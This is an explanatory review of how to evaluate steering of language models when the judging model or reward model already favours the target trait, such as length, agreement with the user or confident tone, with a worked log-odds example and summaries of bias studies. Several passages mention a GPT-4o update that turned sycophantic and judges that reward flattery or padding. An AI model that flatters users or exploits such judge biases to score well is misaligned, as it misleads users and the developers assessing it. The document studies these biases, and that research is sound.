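# Evaluating steering toward traits that evaluators already favour

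## Steering, judges and the problem of a favoured trait

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can answer the same question in many ways. *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, and the *target trait* is the property of answers that the developer or user wants to raise or lower, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Researchers usually use a second language model to judge whether the steering helped, because human readers are slow and expensive. This causes problems when the second model already favours the trait, meaning that its scores rise with the trait whether or not anyone asked for it.

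A user might ask whether to repot a houseplant whose roots have come through the bottom of the pot. An unsteered model might answer, "Probably. Roots at the drainage holes often mean the pot is too small, so go up one size." Steering toward length would add a paragraph on soil, watering and the best season. Steering toward flattery would open the answer with a compliment on the user's sharp eye. Steering toward confidence would remove "probably" and "often", leaving "Yes. The pot is too small. Go up one size." All four versions give the same core advice, and which is best depends a good deal on who is asking.

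### Three ways to steer

The simplest way to steer a model is to put an instruction before the question, such as "answer at length" or "don't hedge". ChatGPT offers a version of this as a menu. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji, and warmth can be set to More, Default or Less. Instructions work rather well. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, had a language model score steered answers from 0 to 4 on the target trait, on following the user's request and on fluency. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single bad score lowers sharply. On the small open model Gemma-2-9B, plain instructions averaged 3.10, the best method based on activations 2.56, and no steering 0.81. However, instructions can't precisely set the strength of a trait, because wording like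 "be somewhat more confident" doesn't specify how much more.

Training steers a model by changing its weights (the numbers that fix how it behaves). The developer collects pairs of answers to the same question, one with more of the trait and one with less, and adjusts the weights until the first kind becomes more probable relative to the second. In the houseplant example, the pairs would set unhedged answers against hedged ones, and the trained model would then drop its "probably" without any instruction. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used direct preference optimization, a common method of this type, to train a small add-on set of weights for each of 19 personal values, and left the underlying model unchanged. Training can also steer a model unintentionally. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that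 made it "noticeably more sycophantic", according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

Activation vectors work on the model while it writes. A language model computes each word in a series of layers, and every layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, generated one set of responses with a trait and another without it, averaged the activations at a given layer over each set, and subtracted:

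v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

They then added a multiple of this vector, α times v, to the activations at that layer during generation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes a method that needs less data, *activation addition*, which takes its vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Adjusting α changes the strength of the steering, a control that an instruction lacks, but setting it too high makes the text repetitive or incoherent. Subbiah and her co-authors therefore searched for the layer and strength that produced the most of the trait while keeping a coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. Results still varied across their 36 traits. Formal tone and capitals for emphasis steered well in both models they tried, while rhyme and screenplay format steered badly.

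Developers can combine these methods. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh added trained weights to an instruction, the values in the answers correlated with the user's ranking at 0.52, compared with 0.37 for the instruction alone and 0.13 for the unsteered model. However, the score for logical quality fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Steering can therefore change, or at least appear to change, qualities other than its target.

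### Personalized alignment and the missing answer key

Alignment usually means training a model toward behaviour that people in general approve of. But with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "a single default can't capture every preference". *Personalized alignment* means adapting a model's answers to the preferences of an individual user or group. For an individual, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines this as covering both content and style. According to *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), the learning problem changes from which response is better on average to which is better for a specific user. If a nervous beginner and an experienced gardener ask the same question about a houseplant, the beginner may want a long answer and the gardener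 a single line, and a personalized system should give each what they want.

It is hard to check whether a model has matched a user's preferred style, because there is no answer key as there is for a mathematics problem. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, point out that chatbot users read responses rather than write them, so there is normally no text of the user's own to compare against. Some benchmarks do use text that people wrote themselves, but those measure whether a model can write like the user, and someone who types in clipped fragments may well enjoy a full explanation. A tester can check whether a recipe for someone with a nut allergy contains nuts, but there is no equivalent test for whether a response is warm enough for a particular person.

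The obvious remedy is to ask the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) think that ideally the person an answer is for should judge it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose not to do this because they wanted to know whether a response expressed the values in a user's profile, and they worried that the user's verdict would also reflect other changes in the response. That seems a fair reason not to use satisfaction to measure value expression, but it doesn't make value expression a substitute for satisfaction. A claim that personalization helped someone still needs evidence that it did.

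The limited evidence is not encouraging. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three annotators compared personalized responses with generic ones and rated 54.6% of the personalized ones no better. The annotators were standing in for the users, which is a weakness. Language models judging the same responses gave higher ratings than the humans did. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared the verdicts of four language-model judges with those of real users of a personalized research tool. The judges predicted what those users liked no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

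### What a judge is asked

Here, a *judge* is whatever scores the answers, whether a prompted language model, a reward model (a model that gives an answer a quality score), or a person. Researchers ask different automated judges different questions, and much of the confusion about steering results comes from treating the answer to one question as the answer to another.

A *preference judge* decides which of two answers is better, or rates how good a single answer is. A *trait-scoring judge* rates how strongly an answer shows a named trait. It should give the houseplant answer that opens with a compliment a high score for flattery, whether or not the compliment improved the answer. Subbiah and her co-authors used a trait-scoring judge with a scale from 0 to 100 to measure whether their vectors worked.

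A *profile-aware judge* is a preference judge that also receives a description of a user and is asked to judge on that user's behalf. The term appears in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where the description summarised a person's listening history. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had a language model play a student with a written profile and choose between two tutors' answers. Two of the researchers judged 204 of these comparisons themselves, without seeing the model's picks. The model agreed with them 74.0% and 73.0% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. That is about as well as a judge could be expected to do here, but two careful readers of the same profile still disagreed on about three comparisons in ten, so the correct choice is often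 unclear. Neither reader was a student of the kind described, and one of them had written the profiles.

The wording of the question does not fully determine what a judge's score measures. Spohn and colleagues told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. When a judge scored the responses for personalization without a user profile to check them against, the average rose from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale. The judge's rating of their general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so it was not simply rewarding better writing. When the judge was given a randomly drawn profile, the personalization score rose less, from 4.87 to 5.48.

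A judge's leanings can also count against a steered answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their judge of logical quality to ignore a response's stance. Human raters gave the most heavily steered responses 3.88 out of 5 and the judge gave them 3.41, a much wider gap than for unsteered responses. The researchers suspect that the judge was marking responses down for the values they expressed, particularly self-regarding ones such as status and achievement. If so, steering reduced logical quality by less than the judge's scores suggest.

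### Reward models, win rates and the logistic curve

A *reward model* is a language model trained to score the quality of any answer with a single number. It learns from preference data, usually records of which of two answers people chose. Developers use the scores to train and evaluate chatbots, so a bias in the reward model can end up in the chatbots too.

The standard link between such numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The model then gives

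P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic curve, and only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give A an even chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives it a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%, so each further point adds less. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The same model turns public votes between chatbots into rankings, often with a different unit. In the French rankings that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses, a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning, or a chance of about 91%.

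Studies of steering mostly report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the steered answer to the other answer. A win rate counts all wins equally, whereas a Bradley–Terry score gives more weight to wins over strong opponents. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) explains this difference for translation systems. The difference hardly matters when the opponent is always the same model without steering, because one figure can then be converted into the other. For example, a win rate of 70% corresponds to a lead of about 0.85 in Bradley–Terry score.

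Two of the model's assumptions listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) fit poorly with personalization. One is that a single number captures how good an answer is, and the other is that it makes no difference who did the choosing. Suppose 70 of 100 users prefer the long houseplant answer and 30 prefer the short one. A reward model fitted to their pooled choices scores the long answer 0.85 higher for all 100 users, including the 30 who prefer the short one. The formula itself doesn't cause this problem. Puech and colleagues keep the logistic curve and give each user a separate set of scores. This is the natural fix, but it requires knowing something about each user.

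### One win, three readings

Now suppose a user wants long answers. The developer steers the model to write them, and it produces four paragraphs about the houseplant. A preference judge compares these with the two-sentence original and picks the four paragraphs. This judge happens to favour length, whatever the question and whoever asked it. The steered answer has won, and the developer may take the win to mean any of the following:

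- The trait increased: steering made the answer longer.
- The answer served the user: it was better for her because she wanted length.
- The answer suited the judge: it would have won for anyone, including a user who had asked for brevity.

All of these can be true together, and the win alone does not show how much each contributed. Counting words easily shows whether the answer got longer, but there is no such count for flattery or confidence, so even showing that one of those traits increased generally requires a trait-scoring judge or a human reader.

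The claim that matters for personalized alignment is that the answer served the user, and it is the hardest one to establish. If the system mistakenly sent the four paragraphs to a second user who wants short answers, and the judge still picked them just as often, its earlier verdicts would be no evidence that length had served the first user. Giving the judge the second user's profile might change its pick, or might only weaken its preference for long answers.

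A judge that favours length may also make the opposite error, recording a loss when the system correctly writes two sentences for the second user. A system that suited both users perfectly would then appear to succeed with one and fail with the other, and a developer who tuned it on those verdicts would make it worse for the second user. Judges also differ in which way they lean. When Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six judges in *EVALUESTEER* without telling them anything about the user, five leaned toward the more verbose answer and Gemini-2.5-Flash leaned toward the concise one.

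## How a judge's liking adds to the measured effect

A steered answer can score higher because it suits its user or because the judge likes the trait, and a short formula can separate the two effects. The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Separate influences on a score therefore add up.

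Suppose a judge compares a steered answer with the unsteered answer to the same question. Let d be +1 when steering adds the trait and −1 when it removes it. Let u be +1 when the user wants more of the trait and −1 when the user wants less. Then

log-odds that the steered answer wins = d(b + m u) + q

This is a teaching model, not fitted to data. The *prior preference*, b, is how much the judge favours the trait regardless of the user or the request. It changes sign with d, because a judge that favours long answers rewards lengthening and penalises shortening. The *matching effect*, m, is the extra credit the judge gives an answer for having the trait this user wants. It raises the steered answer's score when d and u agree and lowers it when they don't. The *side effect*, q, is the change in quality that steering in either direction causes. It is often negative, because steering tends to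 make answers somewhat less coherent.

The quantity m describes the judge's verdicts, not the user's satisfaction. A judge that sees only the houseplant question can't tell whether the user wants a long answer, so its m is zero even if the long answer delighted her.

### A worked example

Take length as the trait, a judge with b = 0.8 and m = 0.2, and steering with no side effects, so q = 0. There are four combinations of steering and user:

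| | User wants long answers | User wants short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward length | b + m + q = 1.0, wins 73% | b − m + q = 0.6, wins 65% |
| Steering toward brevity | −b − m + q = −1.0, wins 27% | −b + m + q = −0.6, wins 35% |

A system that gives each user the answer length they want wins 73% of the time with the user who wants long answers and 35% with the user who wants short ones. The matching effect is the same for both users, and would give a 55% win rate for each if the judge had no preference for long answers. Because the judge does prefer them, sending long answers to the user who wants short ones wins 65% of the time.

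A b of 0.8 is realistic for some judges and much too high for others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when four language models judged summaries of science news, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. That is log-odds of about 1.05, but it may reflect more than b, since a longer summary may also include more of the article. When the researchers held all summaries to a fixed length budget, the average length gap between winner and loser shrank from 13 or 14 words to about one. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, which one extra word can hardly explain.

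Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, came closer to measuring b by building answers from true and false statements and adding empty elaboration independently of how many were true. On their scale, the liking for elaboration was 1.78 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-5.1. Newer judges may have almost none. In the standard verbosity test of *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), five judges from 2026 changed at most 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. If b were zero, both users in the example would get their 55%. But b is specific to one judge and one trait, so a judge that is neutral about length may still favour flattery.

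### What each comparison recovers

Many studies fill only one cell of the table, by steering toward a trait for users who want it. In the example, such a study would measure only the sum b + m + q = 1.0, in log-odds. The result would be the same 73% if the judge had no liking for length and the matching effect were 1.0.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model in which each answer has its own quality and the judge adds a bonus, c, for elaboration. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Even when they gathered 26 times as many comparisons, the data carried no information about c. Writing each answer in both a terse and an elaborate version did work, because the quality of the content cancels when the judge compares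 the two. Such a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one answer that differ in a single trait, gives b directly.

A study of steering can also make progress by filling more cells. Steering each user's answers the way that user wants fills the two matched cells, whose log-odds are 1.0 and −0.6:

average of the matched cells = m + q = 0.2

half their difference = b = 0.8

The average removes the judge's liking but leaves the matching effect mixed with the side effect. If steering reduced coherence somewhat and q were −0.2, the average would be zero despite a real matching effect. If steering improved answers for everyone, the average would be positive even without a matching effect.

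The average has to be taken in log-odds, because averaging the two win rates directly can understate the effect. Here that gives 54%, close to the correct 55%, but for a judge with b = 3 it would give 51%.

Separating m from q takes the mismatched cells, in which each user receives the steering that the other one wanted. Their log-odds are 0.6 and −1.0, and their average is −m + q = −0.2. So

m = (average of matched cells − average of mismatched cells) / 2 = (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2

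and q is half the sum of the two averages, here zero. To fill the cells, researchers can reverse the direction of steering, swap the user profile that the judge sees, or assign the wishes to users at random.

Steering only toward length and halving the difference between the two users, 1.0 − 0.6, also gives 0.2. This shortcut works only if the users' profiles differ just in the wish for length. If the second profile also makes the judge stricter about incoherent text, q differs between the users, and the shortcut counts half of that difference as matching. Using all four cells cancels the difference in q.

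### Where the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes that steering shifts the trait by the same amount in both directions, that the judge's liking rises linearly with the trait, and that win rates stay well away from 0% and 100%. All of these assumptions fail in practice, but the failures affect some estimates more than others.

Steering is unlikely to shift a trait equally up and down when the model already shows a lot of it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) labels a trait "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and steering adds no more than 10 points. Such a trait has much more room to fall than to rise. Increasing the steering strength may not help, because in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout.

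Prompts can be just as asymmetric. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) added matched cues favouring one option or the other to forced moral choices. On two of their three benchmarks, opposite cues had significantly unequal effects in roughly 40% of the cases where the model had no detectable preference beforehand. Some cues pushed the model away from the option they favoured. The study tested moral choices rather than writing style, but there is little reason to expect "write more" and "write less" to be better balanced.

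Suppose the unsteered answers are already long, so steering toward length moves them only half as far as steering toward brevity does. For steering toward length, b then falls to 0.4 and m to 0.1. The matched cells are 0.5 and −0.6, which average −0.05, so personalization looks slightly harmful. Using all four cells gives m = 0.15, the correct average of 0.1 and 0.2. The imbalance instead makes q −0.2, even though steering did no damage.

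The judge's liking may also be nonlinear. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer when the longer one contained padding, but strongly preferred a complete answer to a truncated one. GPT-4o was nearly neutral about padding and also preferred complete answers. Two Gemini models and Llama preferred the longer answer in both tests. Truncation removes content, so some of the nonlinearity reflects quality rather than taste. Still, with a judge like Claude, both lengthening and shortening an answer can lower its score, and a single value of b can't describe both effects.

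Side effects can depend on direction too. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used activation vectors to raise and lower six traits, including sycophancy, in two small models. Coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they raised a trait than when they lowered it. If q is −0.6 upward and −0.2 downward in the worked example, half the difference between the matched cells gives b as 0.6 instead of 0.8. The four-cell estimate of m is still 0.2, because both users receive the same damaged text. A standard knowledge test would probably not detect the damage. In the study, scores on one such test changed by at most half a percent for most of the traits, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

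Steering toward one trait can also change another that the judge likes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made its answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. A judge that favours candour about uncertainty would then give the thoroughness vector credit for the added disclosure rather than for thoroughness.

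Ceiling effects are a bigger threat to m. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, it picked the elaborated answer 100% of the time, which makes the log-odds infinite. A common fix, which Blandfort and colleagues use, is to add half a win and half a loss to the counts. That turns 20 wins out of 20 into log-odds of 3.7 and 100 out of 100 into 5.3, so the result depends mostly on how many comparisons the researchers ran. If a judge always picks the long answer, researchers can't tell whether matching mattered.

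The matching effect becomes hard to detect well before that point. With b = 0 and m = 0.2, steering toward length wins 55% of comparisons for the user who wants it and 45% for the user who doesn't. With b = 3, it wins 96% and 94%. The matching effect is the same size in log-odds, but a study would need far more comparisons to detect it.

When a judge favours whichever answer comes first, researchers often show each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops the preferred position from helping either side, but it also shrinks all the measured effects. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that, for closely matched answers, averaging multiplies the log-odds by 1 − D², where D is the gap between an answer's chances of winning in first and in second place. If equal answers win 80% of the time in first place and 20% in second, D is 0.6 and a matching effect of 0.2 looks like about 0.13, so the judge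 seems less sensitive to users than it is.

### A mathematics persona that won and lost

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, March 2026) shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a judge's liking affected the scores. The researchers wanted to train models to adopt an expert persona only when it helps. A persona here is an instruction such as "You are a mathematician", usually with a longer description of the expert's skills. To find out when personas help, the researchers had each model write questions suited to a persona, answer them with and without it, and score each answer separately from 1 to 10. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the mathematics persona won 68 of 100 comparisons.

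Scores from an outside judge, the larger model Qwen3-32B, did not match Mistral's judgement. On the mathematics questions in MT-Bench, a standard set of test conversations, Qwen3-32B gave Mistral's answers an average of 9.05 without the persona and 6.10 with it. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral had rewarded the persona's wordy, step-by-step formatting instead of correct mathematics.

No user's wish is involved, so m drops out of the model and the 68% gives b + q = 0.75. If the persona made the answers worse, q was negative and b must have been larger than 0.75. That fits the researchers' explanation, but would fit equally well with a liking for any other feature of the persona's answers. The study reports no answer lengths and no comparison at equal length, so it doesn't test whether verbosity was the cause.

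The two results also differ in their questions and measures. Mistral wrote the 100 questions to suit the persona, whereas MT-Bench includes ten mathematics questions, each with a follow-up. One result is a share of wins and the other is a difference in average scores. Most answers can win while the average score falls, if most improve a little and a few get much worse. That can't fully explain the gap here. If 68% of answers had improved at all by Qwen's scores, the other 32% would have had to lose more than 9 points on average to produce the drop, which is impossible on a scale that spans only 9. The difference in questions, the difference in judges, or both must therefore account for some of the gap.

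Mistral may have been unable to check the mathematics. When asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, it correctly answered 35/36 without the persona but counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with it. A model that makes this mistake may well miss it when grading. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit. If Mistral couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, even a mild liking for expert vocabulary or a confident tone could have decided many verdicts.

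The drop doesn't seem specific to the mathematics persona. Across all 12 personas in the study, Mistral's average mathematics score was 6.54, not much better than 6.10, and matched personas lowered its scores in all eight categories of question. In the other two instruction-tuned models that the researchers trained, the mathematics persona lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. Mistral evidently performed badly with persona prompts in general. *Prompting Science Report 4* (2025) tested expert personas on difficult questions with known answers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the personas were in most cases no better than using none. That result makes it unlikely that the 68% reflects better mathematics, but it is no reason to expect a loss of three points.

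Hu and colleagues blamed the scoring of answers one at a time. They then showed Mistral both answers together, in both orders, and counted a win for the persona only if it won both times. Two findings give reason to doubt their diagnosis. Qwen also scored answers one at a time, but it marked the persona's answers down. And Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite pattern when they rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. Judges who compared pairs changed their verdict in about 35% of cases, against 9% for judges who scored answers singly. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judges of speech. They chose the richer content in 57% to 85% of pairs, but single scores showed no consistent advantage for it.

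*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that pairwise comparisons distinguish between systems much more reliably than single scores do. But a judge that must pick a winner will pick one even when it sees almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges kept choosing winners between sets of answers whose average scores differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Pairwise comparison therefore probably makes a judge more sensitive both to quality and to traits it merely likes.

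Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove a judge's liking for length, because the longer answer is still longer in second place. Xu and colleagues found that their biased judges identified 61% of the best answers with or without the swap. A direct test of the verbosity explanation would have Mistral and Qwen score the same persona answers twice, once as written and once cut to the length of the plain answers, with the mathematics unchanged.

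## What judges favour: length, agreement and confident tone

Researchers measure a judge's prior preference by showing it counterfactual pairs, which are two answers that differ in only one trait. If a judge keeps choosing houseplant advice that opens with a compliment over the same advice without one, the compliment must be the reason. These pairs are hard to produce. A study needs hundreds of them, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answers, and the model rarely changes only the intended trait.

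### Rewriting an answer twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a way to cancel the unwanted changes. The simplest measurement compares a reward model's average score for answers that have a trait with its average for answers that lack it. This is misleading if the two groups differ in other ways. For example, if negative film reviews contain more typos than positive ones, a penalty for typos will look like a penalty for negativity.

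Rewriting each answer to add or remove the trait solves most of this problem but creates another. The researchers used GPT-4o as the rewriter, and it corrected typos even though they had told it to change only the trait. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore still mixes the effect of the trait with the effect of corrected typos.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. Take an answer that lacks the trait. The rewriter adds the trait, which gives version A, and then removes it from A, which gives version B. Both versions now have clean spelling, so the effect of the trait is

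effect = score(A) − score(B)

and the original's score plays no part. If the original already has the trait, the rewriter removes it and then puts it back. Averaging the differences over many answers gives the overall effect. The procedure is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

To test the method, the researchers chose a trait that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and a rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so the gain came from the corrected spelling and not the consonant. As the researchers added more typos, the simple comparison and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero.

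Unwanted changes cancel only if the rewriter makes the same ones, on average, in both directions, and the reward model scores them independently of the trait. The first condition is reasonable to assume for typos but doubtful for length. The rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one, and those changes don't cancel.

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of what researchers had called length bias was an artifact of the simple comparison. They also found that adding a trait to answers that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it. A study of steering should therefore use the effect that matches whether the steering adds or removes the trait.

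### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare judges with people. They defined two measures:

- *Skew* is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the trait.
- *Miscalibration* is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice differs from that of most human voters.

A skew of 50% means that the judge has no overall leaning, but 50% is not always the right value, because people may have a leaning too. The researchers therefore compare a judge's skew with the human skew. A judge can match the human skew and still disagree with people on individual pairs, which miscalibration detects. For example, if a judge and a group of people each choose the flattering answer half the time, but on different questions, their skews are equal even though they disagree on every pair.

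Skew measures how often a judge favours a trait, but not how strongly. If a reward model adds 0.05 to the score of every padded answer and the pairs are otherwise identical, its skew is 100%. Yet in the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.05 gives an answer only a 51% chance of winning. For a reward model, the average score difference that RATE computes is therefore closer to the prior preference b. A prompted judge usually returns only a verdict, so researchers have to rely on its skew instead.

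### How judges and people chose

Bharadwaj and his co-authors studied five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user). They used 100 questions for each. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness they used questions about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a poor one.

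GPT-4o wrote the answers and then rewrote them. Four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the two versions. Three people also voted on each pair. Most of the voters were paid online workers, but three of the researchers judged the vague answers because those questions needed expertise.

The prompted judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. In log-odds, the judges' preference is a b of about 1.1 to 1.7, assuming it is roughly equal on every pair. A developer who steered a chatbot toward agreement and scored it with one of these judges could expect it to win at least three in four comparisons, regardless of what users wanted.

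The reward models were much closer to people on this trait, choosing the agreeable answer slightly less often. They did worse on length, choosing the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time when people chose it only 33.7% of the time. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models looked neutral but chose jargon far more often than people did. Reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked them about as much, so the high skew was not a fault.

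Averaged over the five traits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement arises because the human voters disagreed with each other. After the researchers set aside ties and three-way splits, 85 sycophancy pairs remained. Their published agreement rate implies that all three voters agreed on only 19 of these, while choosing between the two answers at random would produce about 21 unanimous pairs. Voters could also break unanimity by voting for a tie, but they evidently had no shared view of which answer was better. No judge can predict a majority that is close to random, so the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on sycophancy is weak evidence of a fault in the models. Miscalibration above 50% on vagueness is a serious failing, because the voters were unanimous on 56 of those 98 pairs.

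The skews are more trustworthy. If people are evenly split and prompted judges choose the agreeable answer four times in five, the judges have a leaning that people don't. It is less clear what the judges are leaning toward. GPT-4o was instructed to validate the user's perspective and mirror the user's language without going "over the top", so the result covers mild agreement but not lavish compliments. Agreeing that modern art is lazy can also change what an answer claims, and a judge might prefer the claim rather than the agreement.

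The length pairs have a similar weakness. In the example the researchers print, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds a recommended 30 minutes a day, examples of suitable exercise and a mention of cortisol, and its language is more technical. Some readers would want the extra detail, so the 60.1% probably reflects content as well as length.

### Where the leanings come from, and an attempt to remove them

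All four reward models had learned from the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues think reward models exaggerate such tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a trait correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 on average, but with people's choices at −0.12.

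The researchers then tried to remove the leanings through training. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the answer that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the answer that people had chosen. They did this separately for each trait, with 500 to 1,000 examples. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

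Nearly all the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 22.7 and 17.0 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. It rose by 3.8 points for sycophancy and 4.7 for lists, both also within the range of chance. The retrained models' skew toward long answers dropped by about 15 points, but their choices did not clearly match people's preferences on length any better. For sycophancy, the reward models had started slightly below the human rate, so training them to score agreement lower moved them further from it.

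### Padding and completeness

Researchers have believed that judges favour long answers since the first years of automated judging. *Judging the Judges* credits Saito and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023. By 2024 Dubois and colleagues had proposed a win rate that corrects for length, and RATE questioned the size of the effect that same year. Later studies disagree about whether judges favour longer or shorter answers.

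*Judging the Judges* tested whether its five judges favoured padded answers, using 50 pairs in spring 2025. The base answers averaged 64 words and the padded ones 178. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, with ties allowed. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, but that is a net difference of only six verdicts and could easily be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model meant to expand the answer shortened it instead. The study scored those pairs by actual length, but they are not clean examples of padding.

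The study's 25 truncation pairs compare a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. Llama chose the complete answer 88% of the time, GPT-4o 96%, and Claude and both Gemini models every time. A good judge should choose the complete answer, but so would a judge that simply favours length, and only the padded pairs distinguish the two.

Combining the two kinds of pair would hide the difference. Claude's score over all 75 pairs would be about +0.25, nearly the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for padding alone. An evaluator who saw only the combined score would conclude that Claude favours long answers, when it favoured complete ones. Ordinary collections of chatbot answers contain both kinds of pair in unknown proportions, which is one reason a correlation between length and score is weak evidence of what a judge favours.

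The study also tested prompts designed to improve the judges. The most elaborate setup asked for step-by-step reasoning and marks on five criteria, ran each comparison in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table compares this setup with a plain prompt. Agreement with people was measured on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the set of test conversations described earlier.

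| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, elaborate prompt | Agreement with people, plain prompt | Agreement with people, elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |

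The elaborate prompt made three of the five judges agree with people noticeably more often, but four favoured padding more than before. Two of its criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, may have encouraged the judges to reward longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning without the criteria also raised the padding score for the same four judges. With 50 pairs, individual changes of this size are uncertain. Still, better agreement with people does not guarantee that a judge has become neutral about length.

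Longer answers often come with headings and lists, which can also sway judges. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges favoured formatted text more strongly than padding, with scores of up to +0.76. If steering makes answers longer and also adds bullet points, judges could therefore prefer those answers because of the bullet points.

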